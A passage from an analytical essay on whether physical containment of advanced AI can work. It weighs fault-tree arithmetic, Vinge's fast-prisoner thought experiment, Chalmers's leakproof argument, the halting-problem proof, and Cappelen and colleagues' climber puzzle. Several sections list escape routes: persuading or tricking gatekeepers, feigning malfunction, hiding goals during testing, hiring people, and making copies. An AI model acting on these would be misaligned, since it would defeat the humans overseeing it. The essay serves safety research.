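Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, so these numbers are only illustrative. If *R* is 5% and containment always fails, the probability of catastrophe is 5%. If the failure rate *f* is 60%, the probability drops to 3%. The reduction is 40% whether *R* is large or small, so people who disagree widely about the danger from AI can still agree that containment would reduce it by the same proportion. This assumes that containment leaves *R* unchanged. The failure rate *f* applies to a self-improving system with unsafe goals, which is the hardest kind to contain.

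Barrett and Baum use "containment" for anything that stops an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, including other AI systems that keep it in check. Physical barriers, such as a shielded metal box, belong to a part they call confinement. Limits on hardware also fit under a separate heading, limits on self-improvement. An AI might improve itself by using more chips, developing faster chips or writing better software, and withholding equipment directly blocks only the first two routes.

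Their text is inconsistent about how limits on self-improvement combine with barriers around a finished superintelligence. According to one sentence, containment fails if either the limits or the barriers fail, but according to the next, the AI gains its advantage only if both fail. The second reading fits their definition better, since a superintelligent system that stays confined has not taken over. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time on the first reading and 25% on the second.

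Barrett and Baum don't assume that confinement always makes people safer, and they cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's argument that connecting an AI to the world could increase safety in some circumstances. Their tree covers only catastrophes caused by a self-improving superintelligence, so it omits those caused by people misusing an ordinary AI or by societies gradually handing over their decisions to AI.

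### What several barriers add up to

An owner can make containment failure less likely by using several barriers. Suppose an AI must get past three barriers to escape, each fails on 10% of attempts, and the failures are independent. All three then fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts.

Real barriers are rarely independent. A manager in a hurry might order staff to suspend all three, or the designers might have made the same wrong assumption about the AI in each of them. Each of these would be a common-cause failure. If such a cause has probability *s*, and *n* barriers otherwise fail independently with probability *p* each, the probability that they all fail is

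$$P(\text{all fail}) = s + (1 - s)\,p^{n}$$

With a 5% chance of a common cause, this gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. That is about 50 times the figure for independent barriers.

| Barriers | Chance of a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 10% |
| Three | None | 0.1% |
| One | 5% | 14.5% |
| Three | 5% | 5.1% |
| Four | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three | 2.5% | 2.6% |

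Even when barriers share a weakness, three are much better than one. But a fourth adds almost nothing, while halving the chance that the shared weakness makes them all fail nearly halves the risk. An owner with money for one more safeguard should probably spend it on making the existing ones less alike, for instance by having different people control the network, the power supply and the door.

Two sets of software rules on the same operating system can share a flaw that defeats both, but an air gap would still hold. This is a good reason to include physical constraints among the barriers. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same caution about shared failures to society as a whole. The people and infrastructure that help prevent a disaster may also be needed for recovery, so one event could damage both prevention and recovery.

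The arithmetic describes a single attempt, but the risk accumulates when attempts continue for years. It also treats *s* as a fixed number. An AI that is capable enough might itself be the common cause, because whatever lets it defeat one barrier could let it defeat the rest.

### Warning, weaker systems and time

A barrier that eventually fails may still slow an escape and make it easier to notice. An AI with an open network connection might copy itself elsewhere in one step. Without a connection, it might have to find out who has access to the building, win that person's trust, and get them to carry a disk past a guard. If staff had a 20% chance of noticing each step, they would notice a five-step attempt about 67% of the time and a ten-step attempt about 89% of the time. These figures are again only illustrative, and they assume that the chance of noticing each step is independent of the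 others, which would be wrong if, for example, one inattentive guard missed every step.

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that giving a system permission to act directly removes a chance to review its actions beforehand. Withholding that permission restores the chance, but review helps only if the reviewers have enough information, competence and time and can refuse requests, and it offers little protection if they approve every one.

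Some barriers would hold most systems even if they couldn't hold the most capable ones. This is useful because an AI doesn't have to surpass people at everything to be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a more limited system can cause serious harm if it has an important job or if many organisations use it. The failures of moderately capable systems would also show engineers where the barriers were weak before anyone built a more capable system.

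People could learn from a contained system only if its capability grew gradually. Barrett and Baum distinguish a soft takeoff, which is slow enough for people to intervene, from a hard takeoff, which is too fast. In a hard takeoff, a system could outgrow its barriers before anyone had learned anything from it.

Experts disagree about which is more likely. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks the control problem can't be solved in the long run. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover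 from a failure. Koçak and colleagues did not judge who is right, but a person's answers to those two questions should strongly affect how much protection they expect from imperfect barriers.

Containment also gives people time to develop other safeguards, such as more reliable ways to give AI systems safe goals. The value of a delay depends on the risk in each later year and on how people use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions on access to AI can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, the urgent priority is to strengthen society's defences before those capabilities become widely available.

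Delay can also have a downside. Barrett and Baum cite researchers who think a soft takeoff is more likely if people build the first self-improving AI early, because it would run on slower hardware. A pause during which chips kept improving could therefore make the eventual takeoff faster. A cap on hardware avoids this problem if it also stops people from stockpiling chips for later use.

### Why Bostrom wants alignment as well

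Bostrom treats capability control as a temporary, auxiliary measure. Unless people intend to keep a superintelligence confined forever, someone will eventually have to give it acceptable goals.

He also expects a superintelligence to have many ways to escape containment. Barrett and Baum list some that he discusses: it might persuade or trick its gatekeepers, affect the outside world through a channel its designers overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that staff would suspend the containment. He also argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence once it had a decisive advantage. If he is right, only the system's own goals would protect people after an escape.

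The fault tree gives a reason to work on both containment and safe goals. Suppose that containment fails 30% of the time and attempts to give the AI safe goals also fail 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen 9% of the time. Containment alone would have to fail only 9% of the time to match this, which would probably be much harder to achieve and would leave people with no second safeguard. However, the two failures could have a common cause. A system that could hide its real goals during testing might persuade its developers both that it was aligned and that they could safely remove the barriers.

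### Getting resources through people

An obvious weakness of the argument from resources is that an AI that can't do physical work could ask people to do it. Bales notes that an AI could become wealthy and hire them. He also thinks trade might suit it better than force, because people would probably respond to force by trying to shut the system down, perhaps with help from other AI systems. An AI that hired people openly might look like an ordinary employer.

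Supporters of containment reply that this route is slow and leaves traces. The AI first needs money, and Grace expects the earnings from its work to go mainly to its owners. It may also lack the legal rights that make trading or owning things easier, and people have good reason to distrust it. It then has to find suppliers, wait for deliveries and rely on helpers who may ask questions, make mistakes or talk to the police. At each stage, a bank, a seller or a neighbour might notice something odd. People can also strengthen some of these checks without changing the AI, for example by screening biological orders.

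Narayanan and Kapoor support part of this reply. They predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, though researchers have been testing AI persuasion since then. An AI could also avoid the need for such persuasion by offering people something they want, such as a well-paid job whose purpose they don't know.

The two are more cautious about requiring human approval for every action an AI takes. They warn that the human tends to start approving actions without checking them, or that the arrangement loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer monitoring that calls for a person only when something looks wrong, which takes less labour but can miss a scheme made up of ordinary purchases.

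The reply is more convincing for some resources than for others. Few people buy dangerous biological materials, and sellers can reasonably ask what they are for. Computing power is much easier to get. Anyone with a payment card can rent a server in minutes, and its owner may never learn what the customer is running.

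## The view that a much more capable system cannot be contained

Most people who think containment would fail against the most capable systems accept that it can hold weaker ones. They argue that an AI far more intelligent than its gatekeepers would find a way out that the gatekeepers couldn't foresee, if it had any contact with them.

"Cannot" is ambiguous here. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people call something impossible either because they have a mathematical proof or because they can't see any way to do it. Most arguments that containment is impossible are of the second kind. One paper does include a proof, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests.

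### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge used a thought experiment to argue that a confined mind could free itself by giving advice. He asked his readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that a prisoner could find the right "helpful advice" over years of the prisoner's own time.

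At that ratio, three years of the prisoner's thinking take about 95 seconds for the masters. If a master hesitates for one second, the prisoner has more than 11 days to plan the next sentence. A limit on running time hardly helps, because the masters would have to cut the power after 0.09 seconds to keep the prisoner to one day of thought.

Thinking for longer doesn't give the prisoner more information about the masters, though. If they take a minute to read and answer each message, the prisoner waits almost two years for every reply and gets at most 60 replies in each of their hours. That would seriously hinder a prisoner who knew nothing about people, but it would hinder a current language model much less, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

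The ratio also depends on hardware, which owners can restrict. If a cap on computing power made the prisoner a thousand times slower, the prisoner's three years of thought would last about 26 hours for the masters instead of 95 seconds. A language model that produces 100 words a second writes about 150 times as fast as a person typing 40 words a minute. That is far less than a million times as fast, although an owner can run many copies at once.

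Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He thought "strong superhumanity" would be a much deeper difference. As an illustration, he suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed probably wouldn't reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. By the same reasoning, a very fast mind of ordinary ability might never think of the advice that would free it, while a strongly superhuman one might think of it immediately and leave its masters unable to understand what had happened. But Vinge admitted it is hard to say what such a mind would be like. His confidence that confinement would fail comes from the example about speed. The systems people fear most would differ in insight, and for those he offers only an analogy.

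The building's layout matters too, because the system's advice can free it only if someone acts on it. One persuaded employee could connect the system in seconds if the building has an unused network socket, but if there is no outside line, the system would have to persuade several people and keep them persuaded while they laid a cable.

### Isolation and usefulness

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered how people might examine an advanced AI before giving it access to the world. One option was to build it inside a simulated environment whose laws let nothing leak out. He called this ideal the "leakproof singularity" and argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that is useful or even interesting must have some effect on people. They must at least observe it, which already lets information out of the simulation.

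The people who built the system could presumably also let it out, so it would only have to make them want to. It could tell them about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. Chalmers thought that a system far beyond human ability could work out from human psychology which messages would succeed. Yudkowsky had tried to explore this possibility through role-plays. Even without a conversation, a system that had read human texts could behave in ways that would lead anyone watching to release it.

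Chalmers concluded that to contain such a system, people would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They would have to avoid talking to it and remove clues that someone had designed its world. Developers of language models fail to meet that condition from the start because they train the models on human writing.

People can build a sealed machine that nobody observes, so complete isolation is possible. Chalmers's argument shows that it would be pointless, because people have to give up some isolation to get any benefit from the system. How much they have to give up depends on what they want from it.

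Suppose mathematicians want to know whether a conjecture is true. The AI writes a formal proof, a simple program checks every line, and the mathematicians see only the word "valid" or "invalid". They learn something valuable from a single bit, and they have to trust the checker but not the AI. A new drug is much harder to check, because no simple program can confirm that it is safe. A chemist has to read the recipe, make the compound and eventually give it to someone.

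Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concentrate on the harder kind of request in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that asking a superintelligence to invent a technology gives it an "incredibly rich channel of influence" even if every other channel is closed. They compare checking such an invention to understanding a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick whoever examines it. This is a good argument against building inventions that nobody understands. It is much weaker against asking for things that people can check easily, but developers may find few products to sell among those.

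An oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions, falls between a system limited to one-bit answers and one that produces inventions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as "not particularly safe", because people could still fall for traps and manipulation or become dependent on the answers. But it also describes them as strictly safer than general AIs and suitable for many extra layers of precaution. Someone could therefore accept everything Chalmers wrote about leaks and still prefer an oracle to an AI with an internet connection.

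### What a contained system can reach

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state the general case against barriers as one premise of a longer argument. The premise is that restrictions on an agent's actions will, by default, fail if the agent is powerful enough. They give four ways this could happen:

- The agent acts through others, such as people it can direct in detail, or through organisations and economic pressures.
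- It uses tools, builds successors or makes copies of itself that the restrictions don't cover.
- It hacks, dismantles or disrupts the barrier, which is always part of the same physical world as the agent.
- It does something that nobody foresaw, because people don't fully understand physics or everything that follows from the laws they know.

Physical constraints are more useful against some means of escape than others. An air-gapped computer with no robot can't copy itself elsewhere or dismantle a wall unless people help it or it finds some effect that its designers overlooked and so couldn't list.

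Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the longer argument is correct. They assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization and leave open whether one is realistic. This makes the premise hard to test, because if a barrier held, someone could say that the agent wasn't powerful enough. They also say that a mathematical model could test the premise about barriers only if it included at least one feature such as other agents that respond flexibly, or effects unknown to the designer. Together with the model's other requirements, this might make a formal evaluation of the argument exceedingly difficult.

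Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with chess. People can predict that they will lose to Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human, even though they can't predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect humanity to lose to a much more capable AI, though nobody can say in advance how.

But a normal game of chess starts with equal pieces. If Stockfish had only its king, it couldn't win however well it played, because a lone king can't give checkmate, and a beginner with a king and queen could learn to beat it. Physical containment is meant to put an AI in a similar position. It is less reliable because people don't know all the rules of the physical world, and because they might give the AI back some of its power in exchange for something.

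According to a review of the book in The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first and might have to manipulate them. If so, people could still stop it during that period by withholding help, provided they recognised what they were dealing with.

They don't expect developers to use that time. In the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, their short answer to whether developers can keep an AI in a box is "They won't." This is a prediction about developers, who already connect their systems to the internet, and it could be right even if good barriers existed.

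### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Yampolskiy makes a broader case that covers goals as well as barriers. He points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before working on it, but researchers are working on controlling advanced AI even though no one has shown that the problem has a solution. He defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concludes that it can't be solved. He thinks people can hope for safer AI at best, which he considers insufficient when human existence is at stake.

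He studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there should also work on simpler systems, and because people might get only one chance with the hardest one. He accepts that some systems are fully controllable, such as a fixed tic-tac-toe program that a programmer can verify from its source code. Like Bostrom, he considers capability control a temporary measure at best.

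Someone who wants a guarantee has good reason to consider the hardest case, but a method that fails there may still work on easier ones. Many possible systems lie between a tic-tac-toe program and a self-improving superintelligence. His definition also requires people to benefit from the AI, so a perfectly sealed machine that benefits no one wouldn't count as a solution. The lack of a proof that control is possible is a good reason not to rely on control, but it isn't evidence that control is impossible.

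Yampolskiy's most important claim for assessing physical containment is that, where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Extinction either happens or it doesn't, but a barrier can still lower its probability, as in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that no one should build a system with even a 5% chance of ending humanity, but someone who agrees can still want a barrier in case another developer builds one.

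### A theorem about judging programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Despite the title, they assume that people have already contained a superintelligent AI perfectly. They ask whether human experts, who can test the AI inside its container before deciding whether to let it out, could be certain that it was harmless.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop, or halt, while others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly predict which will happen for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure would be wrong about that program, which contradicts the assumption that it is right about all of them.

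Alfonseca and colleagues use this result as follows:

1. Let *R* be the AI's program and *D* its input, the state of the world. A function *Harm(R, D)* returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and FALSE if it wouldn't. It must always finish and always be right.
2. A second function, *Control(R, D)*, blocks the program if *Harm* returns TRUE and allows it to run if *Harm* returns FALSE.
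3. Now take any program *T* with any input *I*, and write a new program called *HaltHarm(T, I)*. It runs *T* on *I* without affecting the outside world. If *T* halts, it then runs a routine that harms humans.
4. *HaltHarm* therefore harms humans exactly when *T* halts:

$$\text{Harm}\big(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)\big)=\text{TRUE}\iff T(I)\text{ halts}$$

5. Anyone who had the function *Harm* could use it to solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nobody can do this, so *Harm* can't exist.

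To apply the result to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program that a computer can run, and that it could do at least one thing that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every case.

For example, suppose *T* searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. *HaltHarm* is then dangerous only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for more than 250 years. A guard would have to settle it to decide correctly whether to run *HaltHarm*.

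#### A guard who may refuse

The proof is valid, but it requires *Control* to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A cautious guard doesn't have to allow every harmless program, so it can refuse any program it can't verify as harmless. It would refuse the Goldbach program without using any number theory. It would also refuse many harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones, but Turing's result doesn't rule out a guard like this.

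An air gap cuts the network link for harmful and harmless programs alike, so it doesn't require computing the function *Harm*. The theorem matters for the gatekeeper, who has to decide which answers to pass on and whether to connect the machine.

#### Real machines and particular programs

Turing's result concerns machines with unlimited memory, which nobody can build. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so running it for 2ⁿ steps would show whether it halts. This test is impractical, because even 300 bits have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

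A timer is more practical. If the power always goes off after 30 days, *HaltHarm* can do harm only if *T* halts within 30 days, and the guard can check this by running *T* in isolation on the same hardware for 30 days. But a real AI wouldn't have a separate routine for harming humans, so the guard would still have to predict how the AI's answers would affect the world.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge raised another objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem is about a procedure that works on every program, whereas engineers want to understand particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also argued that developers could in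 principle design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that engineers can formally verify only very restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and they doubt that an AI with such restrictions could help with epidemics or climate change, which is again the conflict between isolation and usefulness. CSER's proposal would also be hard to apply to current models, because programmers don't write a model's weights line by line as they do ordinary software. CSER also accepted that an AI's consequences could still be very difficult to predict in practice.

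The paper's own comparison, to "busy beavers", shows how hard a particular case can be. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that leaves as many symbols as possible on a tape before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and when the paper came out, nobody had identified the one with five states. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge did so in 2024, after decades of work by others. People can sometimes solve one case of a problem that has no general solution, but an AI is vastly more complicated than a machine with five states.

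In practice, Alfonseca and colleagues expect at best a small but nonzero error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They point out that people already run billions of programs without proof of safety, and usually nothing terrible happens. They don't think it is obvious that this experience carries over to superintelligence.

### Letting a system out

Even if these objections are right, nobody can guarantee the containment of a system that is far more capable than people and still communicates with them. The people containing it would have to judge answers they couldn't fully check, and the system might understand them better than they understood it. This argument doesn't show how likely an escape would be, and it applies much less to systems that are only slightly more capable than people.

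Chalmers himself recommended containment for early systems. He thought developing them in virtual worlds was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies, and that people could reasonably expect to have time to observe them. People could then keep systems that seemed dangerous isolated or slow them down, and allow those that seemed safe limited communication first and physical machinery later.

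Yampolskiy has also worked on imperfect containment. His *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) proposed a confinement protocol that "might delay" harm while people benefited from the AI, and he later helped write the containment guidelines by Babcock and colleagues. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by the same three researchers, warns that testing a contained AI with human-level or greater intelligence may itself be unsafe.

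Chalmers and Yampolskiy disagree about what should happen after the tests. Yampolskiy has written that people should never let an AI out of confinement. Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed, because he thought someone would probably build an unconfined system eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

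## The view that partial containment makes the eventual failure worse

If every barrier eventually fails, it might be better for it to fail early, while the AI behind it is still weak. A barrier that holds for ten years gives developers ten years to build something more dangerous behind it. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025. They present the argument as a puzzle because its reasoning looks sound but its conclusion looks absurd, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

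### The doomed rock climber

A spectator watches a rock climber and is certain that she will fall before she finishes. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill her. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

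In the AI version, a system becomes steadily more powerful and is certain to fail at some point. A safety measure prevents the early accidents, so the first serious one happens later, when the system can do more damage.

The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Locking a front door, for example, doesn't make burglars more powerful. Aircraft are a closer case, because maintenance checklists may have helped airlines move to larger planes, which kill more people when they crash. The three philosophers think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this harm, and they leave open whether their argument applies to nuclear safety.

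Physical containment, such as an air gap, doesn't itself make a model more capable. But it could make an eventual failure worse if it makes developers confident enough to train a more capable model than they otherwise would.

### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
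3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so it can be far less severe than extinction. Only the first premise is stated as certain. The second and third are about what to expect on average. If there are spikes and pillows below the climber, a short fall onto the spikes may be worse than a long fall onto the pillows, but the spectator should still expect a long fall to be worse than a short one.

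Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, since an AI could torture people as well as kill them. But for someone concerned only with extinction, the maximum is everyone's death. If an AI could already kill everyone, delaying its failure can't add to the deaths and would give people some more years of life. So the argument bears on extinction mainly when people would survive an early failure but not a late one.

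When the paper's abstract appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. It doesn't quite do that, because safety measures aren't necessarily harmful just because failure is certain. A climber who is sure to fall should still accept a helmet. But the argument depends heavily on failure being certain, and that is the obvious premise to challenge.

### Can safety improve faster than danger?

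People who deny that failure is certain are optimists, in the paper's terms. It isn't enough for them to expect fewer accidents, because a longer wait gives the AI more time to become powerful. They have to expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this:

- Bottlenecking: safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, such as regulators, programmers and devices that cut the power. There is a limit to how reliable any of these can become.
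- The perfection barrier: safety takes precision and harm doesn't. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, but a powerful system can do great damage without aiming at anything.
- Equilibrium fluctuation: if people use AI to improve safety, its ability to protect might keep pace with its ability to harm. Random variation would still put harm ahead at times, and the later this first happens, the worse the result.

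Bottlenecking affects physical containment because people have to keep the network cable unplugged and the circuit breaker working. A limit on their reliability makes failure possible, but failure becomes certain only if small risks accumulate for long enough. The perfection barrier is less of a problem at a single site, where leaving a cable unplugged takes little precision. It becomes serious when people try to keep every dangerous system in the world unplugged every day. Equilibrium fluctuation mostly affects safeguards that rely on AI. An air gap doesn't rely on AI, although a more capable AI may become better at getting people to bridge it.

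A companion paper, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), applies the same three obstacles to monitoring AI systems and switching off dangerous ones. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies that the companion paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this but point out that countries deter one another partly because they are similarly strong, which might not be true of people and a superintelligent AI. If deterrence depends on similar strength, that is a reason to limit an AI's power.

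The argument can survive a good deal of doubt about whether failure is certain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that damage is the square of the AI's power when it first fails. Without a safety measure, the AI fails at power 4 and causes 16 units of damage. With the measure, it fails at power 8 and causes 64. Now suppose that the measure also has a probability *q* of preventing failure for good. The expected damage with the measure is

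$$(1-q) \times 64,$$

which is less than 16 only if *q* is above 75%. A measure with a 50% chance of preventing failure for good would therefore still make things worse on average. The threshold is lower when the delay is shorter. If the measure moved failure only from power 4 to power 5, it would need a 36% chance of success.

### What happens after the first failure

Another reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that although safety measures make the first failure worse, we should also consider everything that follows it. Their example is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. A bystander can save only the village. The bystander should obviously do so, even though this raises the death toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000, because it lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000.

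They answer that nobody can be so sure about AI. A superintelligent system might ignore people, and the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They agree that such cases are complicated.

I think the climbing analogy is weakest here, because a climber with a broken ankle stops climbing, while an AI developer might carry on after an accident. An early failure reduces the later danger only if it changes what people do next. If developers respond by repairing the barrier and continuing, their systems will reach the higher level of power anyway, and a constraint that prevented the early accident would have saved at least 10,000 lives.

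Other holists argue that people would learn more from a severe failure than from a mild one. The three philosophers reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, and that organisations apply lessons slowly. A third group of holists thinks AI's benefits could justify even a risk of catastrophe. The philosophers consider that calculation highly speculative, since a system able to cure cancer could also create a virus.

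### Containment as handles on the rock

The remaining reply is mitigation, which means accepting that the AI will fail but trying to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues list containment as a mitigation strategy. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral for someone an AI is about to infect, as long as it doesn't encourage faster development. But they doubt that mitigation would do much against a final catastrophe, because it faces the same three obstacles. For instance, anyone can make ripples by throwing a rock into a pond, but cancelling them would take extremely fine control, and death can't be reversed at all.

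The pond comparison suits disaster relief better than physical containment, because relief workers try to undo harm that has already begun, whereas a machine without a network connection has fewer ways to cause harm.

Mitigation might also make matters worse by delaying the failure until the AI is more powerful, or by making the timing less predictable. To illustrate the second, suppose damage equals the square of the AI's power at failure. If the AI always fails at power 6, the damage is 36. If it fails half the time at power 4 and half the time at power 8, its average power at failure is still 6, but the average damage rises to (16 + 64) / 2 = 40, because the late failures add more damage than the early ones avoid.

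Cappelen and colleagues concede that climbing "could be a great idea" if easy-to-grip handles are fixed to the rock. The handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall. She may therefore fall from higher up and suffer less, so the height of the fall no longer determines how bad it is.

A physical constraint can work like these handles. The argument uses "power" for the AI's height on the rock, but an AI's capability can rise while the power it can actually use stays low. Extending the earlier illustration, suppose that a constraint lets developers go on until the system's capability reaches 8, but holds its usable power at 3 even when it fails:

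| Constraint | Capability at first failure | Usable power at first failure | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Delays failure only | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Delays failure and limits power | 8 | 3 | 9 |

A constraint that only delays failure quadruples the damage, while one that also limits power cuts it by almost half. With these numbers, any constraint that keeps usable power below 4 at failure is worth having, however capable the system has become.

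The limit might fail along with everything else, of course. Let *h* be the probability that it holds when the AI fails, and suppose that the AI otherwise has its full power of 8. Expected damage is then

$$9h + 64(1-h),$$

which is less than 16 only if *h* is above about 87%. That is a demanding standard for a barrier facing a system that has just defeated other safeguards. If damage were simply proportional to power, the limit would still have to hold in 80% of failures. The standard is this high only because the constraint encouraged developers to double the system's capability. If they had stopped at 4, the damage would be 9 when the limit held and 16 when it didn't, so the constraint could only help.

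An air gap is a weak constraint by itself, because one connection can remove the whole limit at once. Constraints that still work after an escape are better. For example, an AI that reaches the internet still can't operate a laboratory whose instruments have no network connection, and a cap on outgoing bandwidth can slow the copying of its weights even after it has taken over the computers inside the building. A circuit breaker also still works if staff can reach it and no copy of the AI is running elsewhere.

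### When safety attracts money

A safety measure could also make an AI's power grow faster. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up progress and bring the catastrophe closer. They present this as a possibility and give no measurements.

The effect of a constraint depends on whether it leaves the AI with a fraction of its capability or puts a fixed ceiling on its power. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles every two years, reaching 8 in year six. A constraint that leaves the AI with three-eighths of its capability holds its usable power at 3. If extra investment shortens the doubling time to 18 months, capability reaches 16 in year six, and usable power is 6. Damage, which is the square of usable power, is then 36, more than double the damage of 16 that would have followed without any constraint. A fixed ceiling of 3 on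 usable power would still keep damage at 9.

Some physical constraints come closer than others to setting a fixed limit on an AI's power. A robot arm bolted to the floor can't reach any farther when the AI controlling it becomes more capable. A text channel limits an AI to something closer to a fraction of its power, since a more capable system can achieve more with the same number of words.

The funding argument applies better to alignment techniques than to most containment. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred note that training models on human feedback has arguably been crucial in making them reliable enough to sell. An air gap, by contrast, makes the product harder to sell. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls such costs a "safety tax". Its extreme example is a ban on building AI beyond the level of 2010, which would cost so much that many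 developers would ignore it. A constraint with a high safety tax is unlikely to attract investors.

Containment could still bring in money indirectly. A government might let a company train a more capable model because the company promises to keep it behind an air gap until testing is complete. The air gap would cost the company little, and the company would expect to sell the model afterwards. The constraint would then have allowed AI to become more capable, but it would be gone before the eventual failure.

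### Losing the warning from small accidents

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that another reason to worry about preventing accidents is that researchers will keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems remain safe. An accident might convince the public that AI is dangerous and give governments an obvious point around which to coordinate a ban. It would have to be large enough to cause alarm, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to dismiss as an easily fixed flaw.

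They cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody but made nuclear reactors harder to build in the United States. But they note that cars kill more than a million people a year and are still getting larger. None of their examples has held back a technology for anything like the thousands of years they have in mind for AI.

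Sterri and Skjelbred find the worry intuitively appealing but object to relying on accidents. They doubt it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. Companies could describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one might come too late for people to regain control. Their biggest practical objection is that there may be no serious warning, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Preventing minor accidents can also teach engineers how to prevent major ones.

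In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to prepare to use an accident politically if one happens. This position is more modest than refusing the climber her chalk, and it is compatible with keeping every barrier in place.

Containment might even provide warnings without anyone dying. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that narrowly preventing a terrible outcome could be enough to bring about a ban. A barrier that stops an AI halfway through an escape would leave evidence of the attempt. The attempt serves as a warning only if staff notice it and the developer reports it. A barrier that blocked every attempt without recording any would suppress the warning, and this part of the argument would be correct.

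Containment may also make a later ban easier. In the *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI becomes harder to get rid of as its use spreads through the economy. If an AI had never left the laboratory, a government could shut it down without disrupting hospitals or banks.

### Stopping the climb

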